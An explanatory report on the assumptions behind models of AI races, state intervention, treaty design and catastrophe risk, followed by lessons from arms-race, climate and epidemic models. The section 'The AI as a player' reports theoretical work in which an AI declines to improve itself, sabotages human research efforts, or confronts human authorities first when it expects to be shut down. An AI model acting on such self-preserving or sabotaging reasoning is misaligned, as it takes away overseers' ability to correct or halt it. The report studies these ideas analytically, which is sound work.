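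Conitzer notes that leading models have shown several new safety failures in the past two years, and he is not sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. He also considers AI's threat to cybersecurity undeniable after a number of hacking incidents. But these smaller failures may not resemble the catastrophe closely enough for anyone to learn from them how to prevent it. Faster growth would also leave less time between failures.

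### What a state can do

Many accounts of an AI race treat companies as the players and governments as passive. This assumption becomes hard to believe towards the end of the race. A company that built a safe superintelligence would still have to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one a month later. To do so worldwide, it would need power over every government, and it is unclear why governments would let it get that far. Before the company wins, a state can order it to stop, seize its data centres or arrest its managers.

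Giving the state the power to seize an AI project does not always make catastrophe less likely in a model. The government might shut the project down, or it might continue it with more money and fewer outside checks. The games between governments suggest that a state would continue if it fears its rival more than it fears AI. Likewise, the power to pre-empt a foreign project can deter a race or start a war.

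States do not act as single decision-makers either, as the broken promises and abandoned agreements in *Intelligence Rising* illustrate. In 2026, governments responded to an early warning with voluntary measures, but they may be able to do much more in an emergency.

The assumption that a slow state is helpless is also disputable. In Luuk's simulation of digital research, requiring slow authorisation for 10 of 100 possible discoveries cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The intelligent agent wastes little time on bad ideas, so waiting for permission takes up a larger share of its time.

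A government could set up such delays in advance, for example by requiring two people or a physical key for dangerous actions, so it would not need to react at the speed of AI. Luuk admits that this fails if an AI gets around the barriers before anyone responds. Companies would also have a commercial reason to remove these barriers.

### Whether states decide independently

A simple model of a treaty gives each state a fixed chance of joining. If each joins independently with probability 0.9, two states both join 81 percent of the time (0.9²), and ten states all join 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Cooperation therefore becomes less likely as the number of states grows, but only gradually.

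The result changes abruptly once each state considers what the others will do. In Conitzer's game with two equilibria, each player gets 0 if both hold back and −1/2 if both start. A player should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two thirds likely to hold back too. With more than two states, the same threshold applies to the chance that all the others hold back.

Now suppose each state thinks that every other state is 90 percent likely to join a ban.

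| Number of states | All join if they decide independently | Chance that all the others join | What each state does when it responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 81% | 90% | Joins |
| **4** | 66% | 73% | Joins |
| **5** | 59% | 66% | Stays out |
| **10** | 35% | 39% | Stays out |

With two states, the chance of a complete agreement rises from 81 to 100 percent. With ten, it falls from 35 percent to zero, even though each state initially thought that each of the others had a 90 percent chance of joining. If that estimate had been 96 percent, all ten would have joined. A model that draws each state's decision separately can therefore underestimate or overestimate cooperation.

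Game theory does not establish what each government expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues stress that their framework identifies stable outcomes and does not predict the other player's choice. Accounts that end in catastrophe often assume distrust. Amadori and colleagues, for example, assume that superpowers never coordinate. Accounts that end well, such as Plan A, assume that a shared fright leads governments to cooperate.

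A treaty can be designed so that a state's decision to sign depends less on what it expects other states to do. Suppose the ban binds nobody until all ten states have signed. A state that signs then loses nothing if another refuses, because it is still free to start RSI. If all the others sign, it gets 0 by signing and −1/2 by refusing. Signing is therefore never the worse choice, and all ten can sign without trusting one another to do so. They still need inspections to check that everyone complies. The number of states that matter may also be small, since only a few could build frontier AI soon.

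### The AI as a player

Almost every model so far treats AI as something that people build faster or slower. But if AI systems do the research, their own choices might affect whether self-improvement continues. The usual assumption is that they would continue it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes self-improvement as a subgoal that AIs are likely to adopt because it helps with almost any other goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise concludes that AIs able to improve themselves probably will.

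The economist Gans (2018) showed in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that an AI might decline to improve itself. He imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips, in an economy where the stronger can take everything from the weaker. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires switching on one that specialises in gaining power. This specialist would use all its resources to gain more power and would take the paperclip AI's resources too. The paperclip AI therefore has the same control problem with the specialist that people have with AI, and it never switches the specialist on because it would then be unable to make paperclips.

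Gans's result does not rule out an intelligence explosion. The paperclip AI still switches on research AIs, because in the model they have no power to take anything from it. Gans also acknowledges that the danger returns if one AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AIs will have reason not to improve themselves, even if they are not specialised. An AI trained to make paperclips might have learned to value bending metal. If it trained a better successor on the same task, the successor might learn to value casting metal instead, and would compete with it for resources. Giving the successor the same instructions would not prevent this, because the goals an AI learns in training may differ from its instructions.

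The outcome then depends on the order in which an AI becomes able to recognise this risk, improve itself, and give a successor its own goals. Salib considers the order given here the most likely of the six possible ones, because recognising the risk seems to require only part of the understanding needed for self-improvement, and making a capable AI is easier than making one that is both capable and aligned. An AI at roughly human level would therefore recognise the risk and stop improving itself. Salib predicts a plateau at that level, at least if the choice is left to AIs, and suggests that they might even sabotage human efforts to go further.

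One reply is that some improvements, such as faster chips or short-lived copies, carry little risk to an AI's goals. Salib answers that copies could become competitors, and that much greater speed could itself change an AI's goals. Another reply is that even if other AIs stop improving themselves, a single AI that doesn't care about keeping its goals could continue. Finally, an AI that learns to pass on its goals safely has solved alignment for itself, which does not help people if those goals are harmful.

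The threat of replacement weakens the argument further. Suppose a successor would achieve twice as much as the present AI, provided it shared the same goals. An AI that expects to run forever should build the successor only if the chance of shared goals is above 50 percent. If its developers are 90 percent likely to replace it with something that does not share its goals, it should build the successor if that chance is above 5 percent. An AI in a race between companies would be in the second situation, since the companies keep releasing new models.

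So far, companies have made this choice. By September 2026, OpenAI had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

Salib predicted that AI progress would level off, but it has not. This does not refute his argument, which is about AIs that pursue their own goals and decide for themselves whether to improve themselves. It makes the argument less useful to a government, though, because people can order self-improvement that an AI would not have chosen.

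*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the AI as a player against human authorities. The game has a peaceful equilibrium and another in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. If confrontation is worth less to the AI than peace, it cooperates with authorities that trust it. But if it expects them to shut it down soon, it may confront them immediately. A state's power to halt AI could restrain developers but also give a hostile AI a reason to act first. No comparable model combines such an AI with rival states and a response lag.

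### Direction and strength of evidence

| Assumption | Effect on the result | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Growth keeps accelerating until AI is dangerous** | Towards catastrophe | Weak: estimates of feedback strength fall on both sides of zero |
| **Returns diminish before AI is dangerous** | Away from catastrophe | Good that ideas get harder to find; weak on when this would stop AI |
| **Safety research speeds up as much as capability research** | Away | Good for measurable failures; weak for judging whether a new AI is safe |
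| **Disaster comes at one irreversible point, without useful warnings** | Towards | Weak: smaller failures occur, but nobody knows how much they teach |
| **The state acts late and weakly** | Towards | Moderate for voluntary measures; little on emergency powers |
| **A state that takes control of AI projects stops them** | Away | Very weak: its rivalry with other states could lead it to race |
| **States decide independently** | Either way, depending on their number and expectations | Weak: states have clear reasons to respond to one another |
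| **An AI declines to build a successor it cannot control** | Away | Weak: theoretical arguments only, and companies already direct AI to help build successors |

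## Testing such models, and the record of similar ones

Modellers can test many of the inputs to a forecast of an AI catastrophe, even though they have no past AI catastrophes to compare the forecast with. Older models of arms races, climate damage and epidemics show which kinds of error to look for.

### Tests that need no catastrophe

The easiest test is whether a program does what its author intended. For the worked simulation in the section on growth models, a formula gives a failure rate of about 82 percent for random runs at e = 0.5, so a program that gave 70 percent would contain a mistake. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that modellers can do this checking, called verification, with high confidence. They see validation, which means finding out whether the equations describe the world, as the bottleneck.

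Validation usually starts by checking a model against known facts. On his blog, Steve Easterbrook lists some tests for climate models: a simulated climate should stay stable if nothing disturbs it, follow recorded trends under historical conditions, and have realistic seasons. But matching a fact is not evidence for a model if the modeller used that fact to set the inputs. Gan's models reproduce a 75 percent chance of catastrophe only because Gan chose the level of danger that produces it.

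Predicting something that played no part in building the model is a more informative test. The growth equation can be tested this way long before any catastrophe. Anthropic's models were gaining about 29 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index in late 2026. If staff and chips stay constant and e is 0.2, the next 15 points should take 5 months, after which progress should be running at 46 points a year. If e is instead −0.4, they should take 10 months, and progress should slow to 12 points a year by the end. EleutherAI's model can also be tested early, because its runs include the misbehaviour that developers would observe along the way.

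Even if progress did reach 46 points a year, as predicted, the cause might be extra chips instead of feedback. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can fully verify a model of a natural system, because such systems are never closed and more than one model can fit the same observations. Agreement with the data therefore confirms a model only in part.

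Modellers can also change the equations and check whether the conclusion still holds. Capping the growth rate in the worked simulation barely changed the failure rate at e = 0.5, so that result does not depend on infinite growth. Gan's case for a one-year pause by the leading country is less robust, because it holds only if the first country to finish its takeoff ends the danger for everyone.

### Uncertain inputs and uncertain equations

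A Monte Carlo simulation captures uncertainty about a model's inputs but not about the model's form, because every run uses the same equations.

In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, the economist Pindyck (2015) illustrates the difference with the equation that links warming to economic loss. One well-known model uses the square of the temperature rise, but nothing in theory or data rules out the cube. If both versions give a loss of 3 percent of output at 3°C, the square gives 11 percent at 6°C and the cube gives 20 percent. Drawing the inputs at random thousands of times would not show which version is right. Pindyck concludes that we learn nothing from simulating an arbitrary equation with arbitrary input ranges.

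This is one reason why the share of runs that end in catastrophe is not the probability of catastrophe. Another is that the share depends on how the modeller describes the inputs. Suppose a government measure could do anything from nothing to slowing AI development tenfold. One modeller draws the share of speed removed evenly from 0 to 90 percent. Another draws the slowdown factor evenly from 1 to 10. Both cover the same measures, but in the worked simulation they get very different results:

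| Feedback strength e | Runs that fail, drawing the share of speed removed | Runs that fail, drawing the slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 39% | 6% |
| **0.5** | 91% | 49% |

The two modellers have each treated a different quantity as equally likely to take any value. Neither has made an error, because no evidence favours either choice.

The model may also be wrong altogether. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of a catastrophe is

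P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(unsound) × P(catastrophe if unsound).

Suppose a modeller calculates an 82 percent probability for an outcome and thinks the model has a 30 percent chance of being sound. The possibility that the model is sound then contributes about 25 percentage points to the overall probability. The possibility that it is unsound could contribute anything from 0 to 70 points, so the overall probability is between about 25 and 95 percent.

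Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with reassuring results, and used risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. Their concern also applies to the 4 percent chance of catastrophe under Gan's common rule for competing labs. If the model had a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe in that case were 50 percent, the overall chance would be 13 percent, most of it from the possibility that the model is wrong.

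### Richardson's arms races

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms of two countries. Each country builds in response to the other's arms (k and l), slows down as its own arms become a burden (a and b), and has a constant grievance (g and h). If both countries have a response rate of 0.2 and a burden rate of 0.3, their arms settle at a fixed level. If the response rate is 0.3 and the burden rate is 0.2, their arms grow without limit.

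Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support. But a country's own arms industry, or a shared response to some third country, could produce the same growth without the rivals reacting to each other. Richardson himself noted that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

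Later data mostly did not support the equations. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as being in arms races and found that in most of them, the two countries' spending was independent. Smith concludes that there is little evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the equations between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both countries went nuclear. A 2026 estimate of feedback strength could fail in the same way once AI does most of the research.

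The equations also do not model decisions. Richardson said they described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and Fearon notes that the states in them react automatically. The equations therefore cannot represent a government that foresees the outcome of a race and proposes a treaty.

The model was still useful. Britain followed a reaction rule of this kind before 1914, when its policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. In the equations, a third country can also destabilise a race in which every pair is stable. With the response rate of 0.2 and burden rate of 0.3 above, any two countries reach stable levels of arms. But if three countries each respond to both of the others, each country's total response is 0.4, which exceeds the burden of 0.3, and arms grow without limit.

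Richardson's model at least led many researchers to look for data. Smith observes that work using game theory, particularly the Prisoner's Dilemma, has tended to use historical examples as illustrations, not tests. Most game-theoretic models of AI races have the same weakness.

### The price of a ton of carbon

Integrated assessment models combine climate science with economics. Governments have used them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called these models "close to useless" for analysing policy, because some inputs were arbitrary, the damage equations had no basis in theory or data, and the models could provide no information about the chance of a climate catastrophe.

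Pindyck's clearest example is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At 5 percent a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as 76 cents today. At 1 percent, it counts as $37. The economist William Nordhaus used a fairly high rate and got a social cost of $11 a ton, while Nicholas Stern used a low one and got results consistent with more than $200. Pindyck says that anyone who has settled on a discount rate hardly needs the model. This goes a little too far, since the three models used by the US government also differed markedly at the same rate.

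Defenders of the models replied that every model simplifies, that experts who reject formal models still rely on unstated ones, and that policymakers need a number. A government that refuses to choose one may in effect be using zero. In 2014 a US judge overturned the approval of a coal mine's expansion after officials had left out the cost of its greenhouse gases, saying that no standard method existed for calculating it. Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* accepted that Pindyck's criticisms were important, but disagreed with some of his conclusions and said that opponents of climate policy had misused them.

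Some of the criticism also applies to only one kind of model. *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (Weyant, 2017) distinguishes highly aggregated models from detailed ones, which can examine the effects of climate change and ways to limit it without reducing all the damage to a single figure.

Pindyck accepts that the early models helped economists understand how emissions build up, warm the planet and affect the economy. To set policy, he would instead ask experts how likely a few very bad outcomes are. In his illustration, output might fall by 10 percent with probability 0.2, by 30 percent with probability 0.1, or by 50 percent with probability 0.05, for an expected loss of 7.5 percent. These numbers are also guesses, but readers can see and dispute them.

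According to *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide* in Issues in Science and Technology, the National Academies recommended improvements to the official estimates of that cost in early 2017. In March of that year, the new president, Donald Trump, disbanded the group that produced the estimates and withdrew its reports.

### Epidemic forecasts that people acted on

In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London simulated individual people to forecast the COVID-19 epidemic. With no control measures, they expected 81 percent of people in Great Britain and the United States to become infected, according to CEBM's *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19 mortality* (2020). They forecast about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Imperial College London's *COVID-19* added that milder measures might halve the deaths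 but would still leave health systems overwhelmed.

Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course* (2020) reported that the forecast prompted both governments to change their plans. The scenario without any response therefore never happened, so the recorded deaths cannot show whether that forecast was right. Reason pointed out that the researchers had called the absence of control measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour "unlikely".

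Parts of the model could later be tested. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, ran the code independently and reproduced the main results. They found that the model would have forecast British deaths well if it had assumed that each early case infected 3 to 3.5 other people, rather than the 2.2 to 2.4 used in the original scenarios for milder measures. The model correctly predicted that strong measures would sharply reduce the demand for intensive care, and that a second wave could follow once they ended.

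When researchers randomly varied 19 of the program's 940 inputs, some runs gave five or six times as many deaths as the original forecast for the same measures. The range of results still did not fit the recorded deaths well, because the researchers had fixed the infection rate and the points at which the measures began and ended. A simulation of AI development can go wrong in the same way if it varies enforcement strength but fixes the date when the government acts.

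Standard epidemic models left out something more basic, which is how people and governments respond as a disease spreads. In *Behavior and the Dynamics of Epidemics*, Atkeson (2021) found that these responses cut peak daily infections and deaths in the United States to about a tenth of the level in standard models. People became more careful as deaths rose and less careful as deaths fell, and in the paper's model this turns a short, sharp epidemic into a drawn-out one.

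The worked simulation of AI development has a similar gap, because its government does nothing for a year however fast capability rises. At e = 1, every run fails. If the government instead tightened its measures continuously, dividing the speed of development by 1 + 1.5(A − 1), where A is capability, it would cut the speed by 60 percent when capability had doubled and by 93 percent just before danger began. The time to danger would rise from 0.9 to 3.0 years, just long enough to finish the safety work. The finding that even a full halt comes too late therefore depends on the government not reacting earlier.

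This does not show that real governments would react in time. Infections and deaths are easier to count than AI capabilities inside a company. Most people also have a personal reason to avoid infection, while developers and states can gain from faster AI. A government that responds to a rival's progress by racing makes the danger arrive sooner, so a modeller needs evidence about whether governments would slow AI development or speed it up, as well as how quickly they would react.

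### Insight and borrowed authority

Oreskes and colleagues believe that models are useful mainly for guiding thinking and further research. The energy economist John Weyant makes a similar point in the title of a paper listed by C2ES, *Economic Models Provide Insights Not Numbers*.

A simple model can show that an outcome is possible. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rational firms join a race that they expect to leave them worse off. Even if the model's numbers are wrong, it refutes the general claim that rational firms would never do this.

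Working through a model's equations can also reveal an assumption that would otherwise be easy to miss. In Roussel and colleagues' model, for example, fear alone guarantees a joint pause only because the model assumes that a state can pause and still win the race.

Models may also show the direction of a change's effect, but this needs testing too, because the two models Polborn worked on differ on whether adding competitors increases the danger.

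Critics say the equations in such models make guesses look like knowledge. Pindyck writes that such models can create a "veneer of scientific legitimacy". He compares this with the *Limits to Growth* debate of the 1970s, in which computer models supported the claim that the world would soon run out of resources and become poor. According to Pindyck, the models added little to the verbal argument except growth rates and other numbers, but people trusted them because they ran on a computer. They also left out how people respond when a resource becomes scarce and its price rises, which is to use less of it and look for substitutes.

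Refusing to use uncertain numbers is not neutral either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk management cannot avoid rough and disputed probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options. Engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on, and a government deciding whether to slow AI is in a similar position.

Rough numbers do less harm if readers can see where they came from. Gan's three models, of competing labs, a regulator and an international agreement, all rely on the AI Futures Project's figure of 75 percent. If all three indicate a large danger, that should still count as only one judgement, because they share that figure.
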